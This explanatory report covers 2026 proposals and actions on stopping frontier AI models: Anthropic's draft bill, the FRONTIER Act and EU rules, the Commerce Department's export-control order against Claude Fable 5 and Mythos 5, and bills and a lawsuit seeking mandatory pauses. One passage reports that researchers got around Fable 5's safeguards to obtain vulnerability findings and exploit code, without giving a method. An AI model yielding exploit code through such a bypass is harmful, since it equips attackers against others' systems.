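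Under Anthropic's draft AI bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge of the federal district court in Washington to order a model's suspension, and no other department or official could suspend one, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Independent evaluators would have to tell the department about an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

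Press accounts mention no standard of proof, time limit or appeal. Unless the bill set its own rules, those for ordinary federal civil cases would probably apply. Commerce would have to show that its claims were more likely true than not, and the losing side could appeal. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, usually for up to 14 days.

| | EU Article 93 | Anthropic's June framework | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft |
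|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Commission | An agency or a court | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge in Washington |
| Harm threshold | Systemic risk, with no figure | Significant risk of catastrophe | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same figures |
| Must the risk be imminent? | No | Only for emergency measures | Yes, but "present" risk counts | Yes |
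| Standard of proof | "Necessary and appropriate" | A finding in a report or evaluation | "Adequate evidence" at a hearing | None reported |
| Time limit | None | A set period for emergency measures | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | None reported |
| Appeal | EU General Court | Fast-track court review | Federal court, after a final order | None reported |
| Status | In force | Company proposal | In committee | Draft, partly under revision |

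An Anthropic spokesperson said that the draft "represents the proposals" in the June framework, but this is only partly true. The framework suggested going through a court as one option among several, and it would have allowed action against a significant risk that was not imminent. It used imminence to determine when the government could act before a court ruled. Under the draft, the government can block a model only if the risk is imminent.

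The draft is also less strict about evaluators than the framework, which warned of "evaluator shopping", where companies choose the most lenient evaluator, and suggested that the government rate evaluators and sometimes assign them at random. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said that they would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Commerce would need evidence to take to a judge, so a lenient evaluator could prevent a stop order by finding no problems.

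### A disputed finding about cyberattacks

Suppose a developer releases a model worldwide. Researchers then ask 20 people with no security training to shut down a realistic copy of a payment network. Eight of them succeed with the model's help, and nobody succeeds without it. The researchers estimate that a real attack would cost $3 billion. The developer replies that the copy was easier to break into than a real network, and that a new filter blocks most of the requests. Nobody knows of any planned attack.

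In the EU, the AI Office could demand the developer's test results, then rerun the experiment with the new filter in place. It would not have to show that an attack was close. If the filter worked, the developer could offer to keep it on, and the Commission could make that commitment binding. Otherwise, the Commission could restrict the model or have it withdrawn. The law sets no deadline for these steps, and a small office might take months. Any measure would apply only in the EU market, so someone elsewhere could still use the model to attack a European bank.

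The FRONTIER Act would allow a much faster response. If the Secretary of Commerce made a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk, a provisional order could take effect on 1 March. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. The order could be limited to versions without a specified safeguard, which would suit a dispute about a filter.

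The developer would have until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to rule. The provisional order would expire by 15 April, but the Secretary could replace it with a final order lasting 90 days, and could renew that order after a new finding. Courts could review the case only on constitutional grounds until there was a final order, so the model could be off the market for about six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence.

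At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show "adequate evidence". Federal contracting rules use the same phrase for information that supports a reasonable belief, which is a lower standard than proof that something is more likely true than not. The order might well survive even if a neutral expert thought there was a 40 percent chance that the researchers were right. The developer's best defence might be that equally good help was already public, because the bill excludes risks from publicly available assistance.

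Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would probably lose its case with the same 40 percent figure if the ordinary civil standard applied. The department would also have to convince the judge that the risk was imminent, with no known attacker. The model would stay available during the case unless the judge granted a temporary order.

### Does a requirement of imminence come too late?

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The second claim is plausible because an official can now at least try to use an older statute, while under the draft only a judge could suspend a model.

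Requiring imminent danger can prevent a justified stop order when the risk is spread over time. Suppose that in any month a model has a 2 percent chance of enabling a $5 billion attack. An attack is never likely to happen soon, so a judge who required imminent danger would never act. Yet the chance of at least one attack within a year is 1 − 0.98^12, or about 22 percent. The expected damage is $100 million a month, so a stop order would be worthwhile if the lost use of the model cost less than that per month.

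Much therefore depends on whether the risk or the harm has to be imminent. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". On a natural reading, the model in this example already presents the risk, so the Secretary could act even though no attack was near. A court might still require more because of the word "imminent", but the definition gives the government a good argument. Without a similar definition, a judge applying Anthropic's draft could more easily conclude that the harm itself had to be close.

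Open weights make the timing worse, because an order is useful only before publication, when an attack may still look remote.

Supporters of an imminence requirement have a real worry too, which is that an official with a grudge against a company could always cite a distant danger, since almost any capable model might do great harm someday. Under the requirement, the government must explain what could go wrong soon and how. The worry is concrete for Anthropic, which lost access to two of its own models from 12 June to 1 July because of export controls. But other safeguards can limit abuse without requiring officials to wait. The FRONTIER Act, for example, requires written reasons, conditions for lifting the order and a report to Congress within three days.

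The size of the threshold also limits what either American text could stop. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, objects that the government would see many incidents but could act only on large ones. The break-ins by AI models this summer would probably not have met the threshold unless officials could show that similar behaviour might cause a billion dollars in damage. The EU's definition has no such figure, so the Commission could respond earlier to a pattern of smaller incidents if the AI Act applied.

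### An agency or a judge?

American law already uses both agency orders and court orders against unsafe products. The Consumer Product Safety Commission has to go to court to have a product declared an imminent hazard, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground an aircraft by emergency order. An agency can act within hours and employ people who understand the technology. A judge is harder for a president or a company to pressure, but usually has no technical training and hears only the evidence the two sides present.

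An agency with the power to block or recall a product may still be slow to use it. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and grounded it only after a second crash in March 2019. Officials regulating AI may hesitate in the same way when a model is popular and estimates of its risk are uncertain.

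The people drafting these rules also have a stake in them. When Anthropic proposed its framework in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the company would be accused of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance. In October, critics instead accused it of protecting its business with weak rules. A developer has an obvious reason to prefer a high threshold, a judge and no other route, though that does not make the arguments for them wrong. Semafor reported that AI labs and advocacy groups were already commenting on the Senate's draft in September, while it was still hidden from the public.

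Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the October draft put the framework's ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that a company circulating a bill is showing what it would settle for. That seems right, since congressional staff often start from text they are given. The company has promised lawmakers that it will rewrite the part on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

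The best compromise is probably one that Anthropic suggested in June and then left out of the reported draft. An agency could restrict a model at once, but the order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. With a 14-day limit, the payment-network model would be offline while the researchers and the developer prepared their evidence. A hostile official could not keep a safe model off the market for long without convincing a judge. The FRONTIER Act comes fairly close, but it makes the developer wait up to 45 days and then requires the court to defer to the Secretary unless the decision was arbitrary or unlawful.

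Even that design would leave the first decision to the company. The advocacy group ARI criticizes the FRONTIER Act for this, because the act lets developers weigh a risky model's benefits against its dangers before releasing it. A fast stop order can limit the damage from a bad decision if the model is hosted. For an open-weight model, the agency would have to learn of the danger and act before the developer published the weights, but the FRONTIER Act doesn't require the developer to report on a new model until its release.

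## The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, and the company switched both off worldwide within hours. The government had never before used export controls to cut off access to an AI model. It lifted the order on 30 June, before any judge had ruled on it, so the main legal questions are still unresolved.

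### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

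Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

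The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "until further notice" the company needed a licence to provide either model to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reasons for the order. The licence requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

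The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An internet address gives a user's rough location but doesn't reveal their nationality. The company therefore disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that a narrow bypass should not be grounds for recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

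### Two accounts of the same report

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the government's account, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a bypass that could make Fable 5 work as a cyber weapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

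Anthropic says officials offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. According to a commentary from the think tank CEPA, the company also says they gave it a 90-minute ultimatum with no technical details. Anthropic later ran its own comparison and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

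This comparison is the best public evidence about the bypass, and it weakens the government's case considerably. But it comes from the company with the most to lose, and it covers only what the Amazon researchers obtained. The same technique might have worked on more dangerous requests. Anthropic denies that the bypass exposed any abilities unique to Mythos, and Lutnick's letter contained no technical finding that outsiders could compare with that denial.

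The bypass also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which lacked many of those safeguards by design. Concern about China might explain it. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. A related claim, that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, came from a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised it, according to Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026).

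The documents fit this second worry better. Lutnick cited a rule about foreign military intelligence and discussed "diversion risks" in his next letter. But if the problem was a few partners, he could have barred only them.

### How Anthropic got the models back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and the two sides then talked daily. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for more than 100 named US companies and agencies, but Fable 5 stayed blocked. The exemption covered their foreign employees, so they did not have to sort their staff by nationality. Lutnick also restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

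On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models. Fable 5 returned to the public the next day, while Mythos 5 at first went only to the approved organisations.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the testers did think the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why the models had to stay offline until the new filter was ready.

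In his letter, Lutnick cited Anthropic's promises as the reason for lifting the order. According to the broadcaster DW, the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. The exact terms remain undisclosed, as the law firm Spencer Fane points out.

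The 18-day order on two models left Anthropic with open-ended duties that extend to models it has not built yet. The European Commission can also end a case by accepting a provider's commitments, but under a published statute written for AI. Lutnick summed up his standard as "They've done what we asked" in a September interview quoted in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

### An "is informed" letter

Export controls usually work through public rules that list which items need a licence and for which countries. In an "is informed" letter, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) instead privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public comment.

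Commerce has regularly sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. An order covering every foreigner in the world was new. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary licence applications.

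Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes:

- 15 C.F.R. § 744.22 lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia.
- 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

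Neither provision fits the order well. The first concerns the intelligence services of a few countries, but the order applied to a programmer in Canada. Commerce could answer that a spy can pose as a Canadian programmer, so only a worldwide rule would work. That is true, but the same reasoning would justify a worldwide ban on almost any useful online service. The second provision requires an interagency process and public notice, which Commerce seems to have skipped.

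### Does answering a prompt export anything?

Commerce can use these powers only over exports of items it controls. Giving a foreigner something inside the United States can count as a "deemed export", but only if it is controlled "technology" or source code. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item. This raises the question of what Anthropic released when Fable 5 answered a foreign customer's prompt.

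| Possible export | Whom a control would reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who can access them | Customers never receive them |
| Particular answers, such as attack code | Foreign users who get such answers | Most answers contain nothing that Commerce controls |
| Access to the running model | Every foreign user | Commerce has treated remote use of software as a service, not an export |

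Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the order has at least a plausible legal framework. The model's weights are the easiest to count as technology, though controlling them could deny access to some of the researchers needed to fix the model. Answers that help someone carry out cyberattacks could arguably count as technology too. To justify banning all foreign access on that basis, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block those answers. Rozenshtein is much less sure that using a model remotely is itself an export.

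*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, is more sceptical. It argues that a user receives a reply but never sees the weights, architecture or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. Commerce might reply that a rival could use the answers to distil a copy of the model. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answer shouldn't count as a release just because it could be used for distillation.

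Commerce's past opinions also weaken its position. Mayer Brown points to three, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treat remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend those rules to remote access. The vote suggests that members thought Commerce lacked this power, although legislators sometimes vote to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

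The sceptics have the better argument about the order Lutnick issued. When a Canadian developer asks Fable 5 to draft a contract, she receives neither the weights nor anything that would help build a weapon. Commerce can object only that another user might ask for something else. Rozenshtein's reasoning would better support a narrower order, such as one requiring Anthropic to keep specified kinds of attack code from foreign users.

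But a challenger would probably need more than the better argument to win. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual rules for court review of agencies. In 2022 a textile company in China argued that Commerce could not restrict exports to it over human rights abuses. Judge Katsas of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered whether Commerce had broken "clear and mandatory" limits, and the company lost. A court could therefore leave an order in place because the law was unclear, even if it thought Commerce had probably misread the word "release".

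### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for managing legal cases, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the order cancelled, after its Canadian developers lost access to Fable 5. The company argued that the order exceeded the government's authority under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). The emergency powers act bars the government from restricting "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

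Legion dropped *Legion LegalTech v. United States* after access returned, so the case settled nothing. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, as saying the case was about whether an agency could shut off AI infrastructure "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Courts can continue with a case after the government backs down if the government is likely to repeat the action against the same party. Lutnick's threat to reimpose the controls might have met that test, but a small company has little reason to keep paying lawyers once its service is working again.

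Members of Congress also failed to get the standard explained. On 18 June two Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence Commerce had, whether other models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had been able to fix the problem first, and what would have to happen before Commerce lifted the order. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act the following month.

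Kessler answered some of this at the July hearing, saying the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He pointed to CAISI as the office that makes such assessments. He also said companies now knew BIS had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the voluntary review in the June executive order. Asked about making more rules in advance, he replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

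### Constitutional limits on stop orders

Congress could remove the doubts about the word "release" by passing a clear law. But some constitutional limits on stop orders would apply no matter how clear the law was.

The First Amendment may be the most important. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which block speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. The closest precedent also involves export controls. In the 1990s the government required the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before posting an encryption program's source code online. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three appeals judges held that the code was speech and the licensing scheme an unlawful prior restraint. Officials had almost unlimited discretion and could leave applications undecided indefinitely, and courts could not properly review a refusal. Lutnick's letter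 raises similar problems because it had no criteria or end date.

*Bernstein* is a weak precedent, however. The full court agreed to rehear the case, which stripped the panel's opinion of its authority, and the government loosened its rules before there was a new ruling. Courts also disagree about when code is speech. An appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected. Another rejected that approach in February 2026, in a case about files for making guns on 3D printers, and required further signs that the code was expressive. Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asked the Supreme Court in August to settle the question. The Court had earlier denied Stagg P.C.'s *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2017), which made a similar challenge to licences for exporting technical information about weapons.

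A model's weights have a weak claim to protection as speech because they are billions of numbers that nobody can read. Its answers have a stronger claim, because people read them and the First Amendment also protects the right to receive information. If the answers are protected, the June order would be very hard to defend, since it cut off help with harmless tasks, such as writing wedding speeches, in order to stop help with hacking. An order limited to working attack code would have a much better chance, because the government could argue that it was regulating what the code does.

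The Constitution also requires due process, which usually means notice and a hearing before the government takes someone's property. In an emergency, officials can act first if a hearing follows promptly. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that a Chinese-owned company should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it before the president ordered it to sell wind farms near a Navy site. Anthropic received a letter with no reasons, so its complaint would be strong, particularly about the period after the first few days. The government would reply that nobody has a constitutional right to export, but that argument is weaker where the order disrupted contracts with customers in the United States. The meetings from 15 June also gave Anthropic some chance to respond, though not before a neutral judge.

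Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political importance. The doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February decision against the administration's emergency tariffs, according to Rasser, and Legion relied on it. Deciding who may use frontier AI worldwide is surely a major question. But Congress wrote the export law with emerging technologies in mind, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh has argued that the doctrine should not apply in national security cases. Nobody has tested the doctrine against an order like this one.

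In all these disputes, judges would probably defer to officials about how dangerous a model is. Two rulings on the Pentagon's separate decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk show how much the outcome depends on the court. In August a California judge found the label was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit accepted the Pentagon's security reasons (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider.

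Anthropic might also have claimed that the June order was retaliation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on comparable models. But officials also pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 that month, which suggests they were worried about cyber capabilities in general.

| Argument against the June order | How strong it is | Would a clear statute remove it? |
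|---|---|---|
| Remote access is not an export | Strong on the text, but a court may require a clear violation | Yes |
| Major questions doctrine | Reasonable, but untested for export controls | Yes |
| Due process | Strong on the missing reasons, weaker for foreign sales | Only if it required notice and a prompt hearing |
| First Amendment | Strong if a model's answers are protected speech, which is unsettled | No, but a narrow order could survive |
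| Retaliation | Depends on evidence of officials' motives | No |

### Was the speed worth the cost?

Officials had a reasonable case for acting quickly. If a bypass gives attackers new abilities, they can use them within hours, and nobody can take back what they learn. Hoefer similarly argues that waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that on Friday evening officials see a 5 percent chance that the bypass unlocks all of the model's hacking abilities, in which case attackers would do $1 billion of damage a day. The expected damage is $50 million a day. If a shutdown costs users $30 million a day, officials should order it, even though it will probably turn out to be unnecessary. If three days of tests then reduce the chance to 1 percent, the expected damage falls to $10 million a day, and officials should restore the model. The need for speed can therefore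 justify a shutdown over the first weekend, but an 18-day shutdown needs evidence that the tests did not lower the estimated risk.

Rasser proposes giving an agency 72 hours to check a specific claim against what it already knew about the model. The agency could then issue a temporary order, followed by a written decision within 30 days, and the order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline. The agency could also choose a milder measure than a shutdown, such as a required patch or closer monitoring. CAISI has the expertise to start this work but only about 30 staff.

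Security experts complained that the shutdown hurt the people who defend computer systems. More than 80 of them, led by Alex Stamos, signed an open letter arguing that attackers could get similar abilities elsewhere. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, illustrates what defenders stood to lose with the example of the Firefox team, which had fixed in a single release 271 bugs found by Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos 5. He adds that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. That difference is too small to tell which model is better, and neither is Mythos 5, so the test cannot show that rivals had caught up with it.

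Some of Krikorian's other figures suggest that the loss was smaller than it sounds. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 bugs in open-source software, of which only 97 (about 6 percent) had patches. Patching lagged far behind discovery, so a short break in finding more bugs would have done limited harm, unless defenders were also using the model to write the patches. Lutnick could have avoided much of even that harm by exempting trusted partners on 12 June, as he did two weeks later.

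### How the order works as a limit

The order was binding. Anthropic disagreed with it publicly but complied the same evening. The penalties help explain why, since a wilful violation of the export law can bring up to 20 years in prison and each unlicensed export can count as a separate violation. Compliance was also easy because both models ran on servers that Anthropic could control, whereas a letter could not have had the same effect on an open-weight model.

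The order was much worse as a rule for other developers to follow, because it had no published threshold and they could not tell whether they might be next. Hoefer distinguishes two standards that Commerce could have used. The first would restrict a model only if it gives attackers something they cannot already get. The second would restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if other available models have it too. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models would be a nearly complete defence under the first standard but irrelevant under the second. The first is better for a model already on the market, because removing one of several equivalent tools protects few people. The second is easier to administer, because officials don't have to keep track of what every other model can do.

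Lutnick's first letter also set no condition for bringing the models back online. Anthropic could apply for a licence, but it did not know what it would have to prove. Commerce could have set a simple condition, such as promising to lift the order once CAISI had tried the reported technique 300 times without success. If the technique still worked 1 percent of the time, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be about 5 percent. The test would not rule out other ways around the safeguards, but Anthropic would have known what to fix, and once the models passed, Commerce would have needed a new reason to keep them offline.

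## Mandatory pauses

A mandatory pause is a required halt to training or deployment, either for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. It applies to every model of a certain kind, including models nobody has built yet, whereas the stop order that took two of Anthropic's models offline for 18 days in June applied only to those two. As of December 2026, no country has imposed a mandatory pause on frontier AI. Two bills in Congress would pause data centre construction, and a lawsuit in San Francisco seeks a halt to new models at five companies.

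### What stops, what starts it and what ends it

If a pause stops only release, developers can keep training and, after six months, have much better models in-house than the public has. If a pause stops only training, existing models stay on sale, and developers can use them to look for better training methods. A pause on internal use would prevent that, but it would be the hardest kind for outsiders to check, and it would interrupt safety research on the newest models.

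A pause can begin on a date, after an incident or when a model reaches some measured capability. A date is easy to apply but has no connection to danger. An incident gives officials a reason that the public understands, but by then someone may already have been hurt. A capability trigger could start a pause before any harm, but someone has to measure the capability. By one indicator, Anthropic's research speed-up was 1.97 against a threshold of 2, so close that officials would have argued about whether the pause had begun. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the trigger in the House's AI Kill Switch Act is instead the government's judgement that a model is too dangerous.

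How a pause ends matters at least as much as how it starts. A pause with a fixed end date expires unless someone extends it, even if the problem that prompted it remains. A pause that ends only when developers produce certain evidence gives them a reason to produce it, but could last forever if they can't. If ending a pause requires a vote, anyone able to block the vote can keep the pause in place, as 41 of the 100 US senators usually can.

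### From an open letter to bills in Congress

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, who included Elon Musk, asked all labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly.

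No major lab paused training in response to the letter. The letter didn't define how to measure whether a system was "more powerful" than GPT-4, and OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute. Sam Altman said a few weeks later that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so the pause might have changed very little for the leading lab.

In October 2025 the same institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, signed it. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in", though nobody has said how to measure such a consensus. The proposal was narrower than the 2023 demand because it did not restrict ordinary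 models, but it had no end date and put the burden of proof on the developers.

By 2026 some lab leaders were asking for a slower pace. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said early in the year that they would support slowing down if others did too, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for the pace of development to be controlled, and Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed it within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, notes that they had yet to agree on what "slow" meant. David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, everyone would know their calls were a bid for regulatory capture. But refusing to slow down alone wouldn't prove that,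 because a company can sincerely want everyone to pause and still lose by pausing alone, as in the two-lab example.

Two moratorium bills are before Congress, and neither would stop anyone from training or releasing a model. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the first, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on 25 March. It would ban building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States until Congress had passed laws that met a long list of conditions. These include federal approval of AI products before release, as well as conditions on workers' share of the gains, electricity bills, the climate, local consent and union jobs. Even then, the moratorium would end only if one of those laws expressly ended it.

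Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and nine other Democrats introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) on 24 June. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) still listed the House bill as pending in committee in late August. The Senate bill had not moved beyond its first referral by June, according to Congress Docket's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Both bills will lapse unless this Congress passes them before it ends on 3 January 2027.

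A third bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would pause AI development itself. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled it on 23 September. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that they introduced it that day, though Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described it as still unnumbered. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A licensing system would then replace the pause, requiring developers to have a charter from the department and its approval before each public deployment.

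The 10^25 threshold is the same as the EU's, and Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download in 2024, is above it. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence even more broadly, as any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some current models arguably qualify. Since the department would also supervise the destruction of superintelligence, the act, read literally, could require it to destroy products that companies sell today. The penalties are up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

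The condition for ending the pause is also easy to manipulate. An administration could prolong the pause by leaving jobs in the department empty, or end it quickly by filling them and issuing a few lenient rules.

| Proposal | What stops | What starts it | What ends it | Whom it would bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training beyond GPT-4 | Publication of the letter | Six months or more | Nobody |
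| 2025 statement | Superintelligence | No date given | Scientific consensus and public support | Nobody |
| Data centre bills (in committee) | Building and upgrading AI data centres | Enactment | New laws, one of which ends it | Builders and owners in the US |
| Sanders–Casar bill (proposed) | Work on systems at or above 10^25 operations | Enactment | A staffed department with rules | Anyone under US law |
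| San Francisco suit (undecided) | New models | A court order | A later court order | The companies it names |

Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that multiple employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, but that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won control of Congress in November, so the sponsors will have a friendlier committee chairman if they reintroduce the bill in January. They would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

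### The suit in San Francisco

On 12 November four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. The nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). In September another plaintiff, the Alliance for Secure AI, had declined to endorse the Sanders–Casar ban because it wanted "a more measured approach".

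The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including developing superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. The complaint cites the executives' own warnings of catastrophe as support.

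To win an injunction under this law, a private plaintiff must first show that the practice cost it money or property. Staff time can count as such a loss. In 2023 the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer because the association had spent staff time responding to the insurer's policy. A group that diverted staff to deal with AI risks might also qualify, as long as the work was not just preparation for the lawsuit.

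Showing that the practices are unlawful will be harder. A plaintiff normally does this by identifying another law that the practices break, and no statute in force forbids building superintelligence. The plaintiff could invoke general rules, such as those against public nuisances, but these are vague. The executives' warnings help show that harm was foreseeable, but a warning about the industry's direction doesn't prove that any particular model is unreasonably dangerous.

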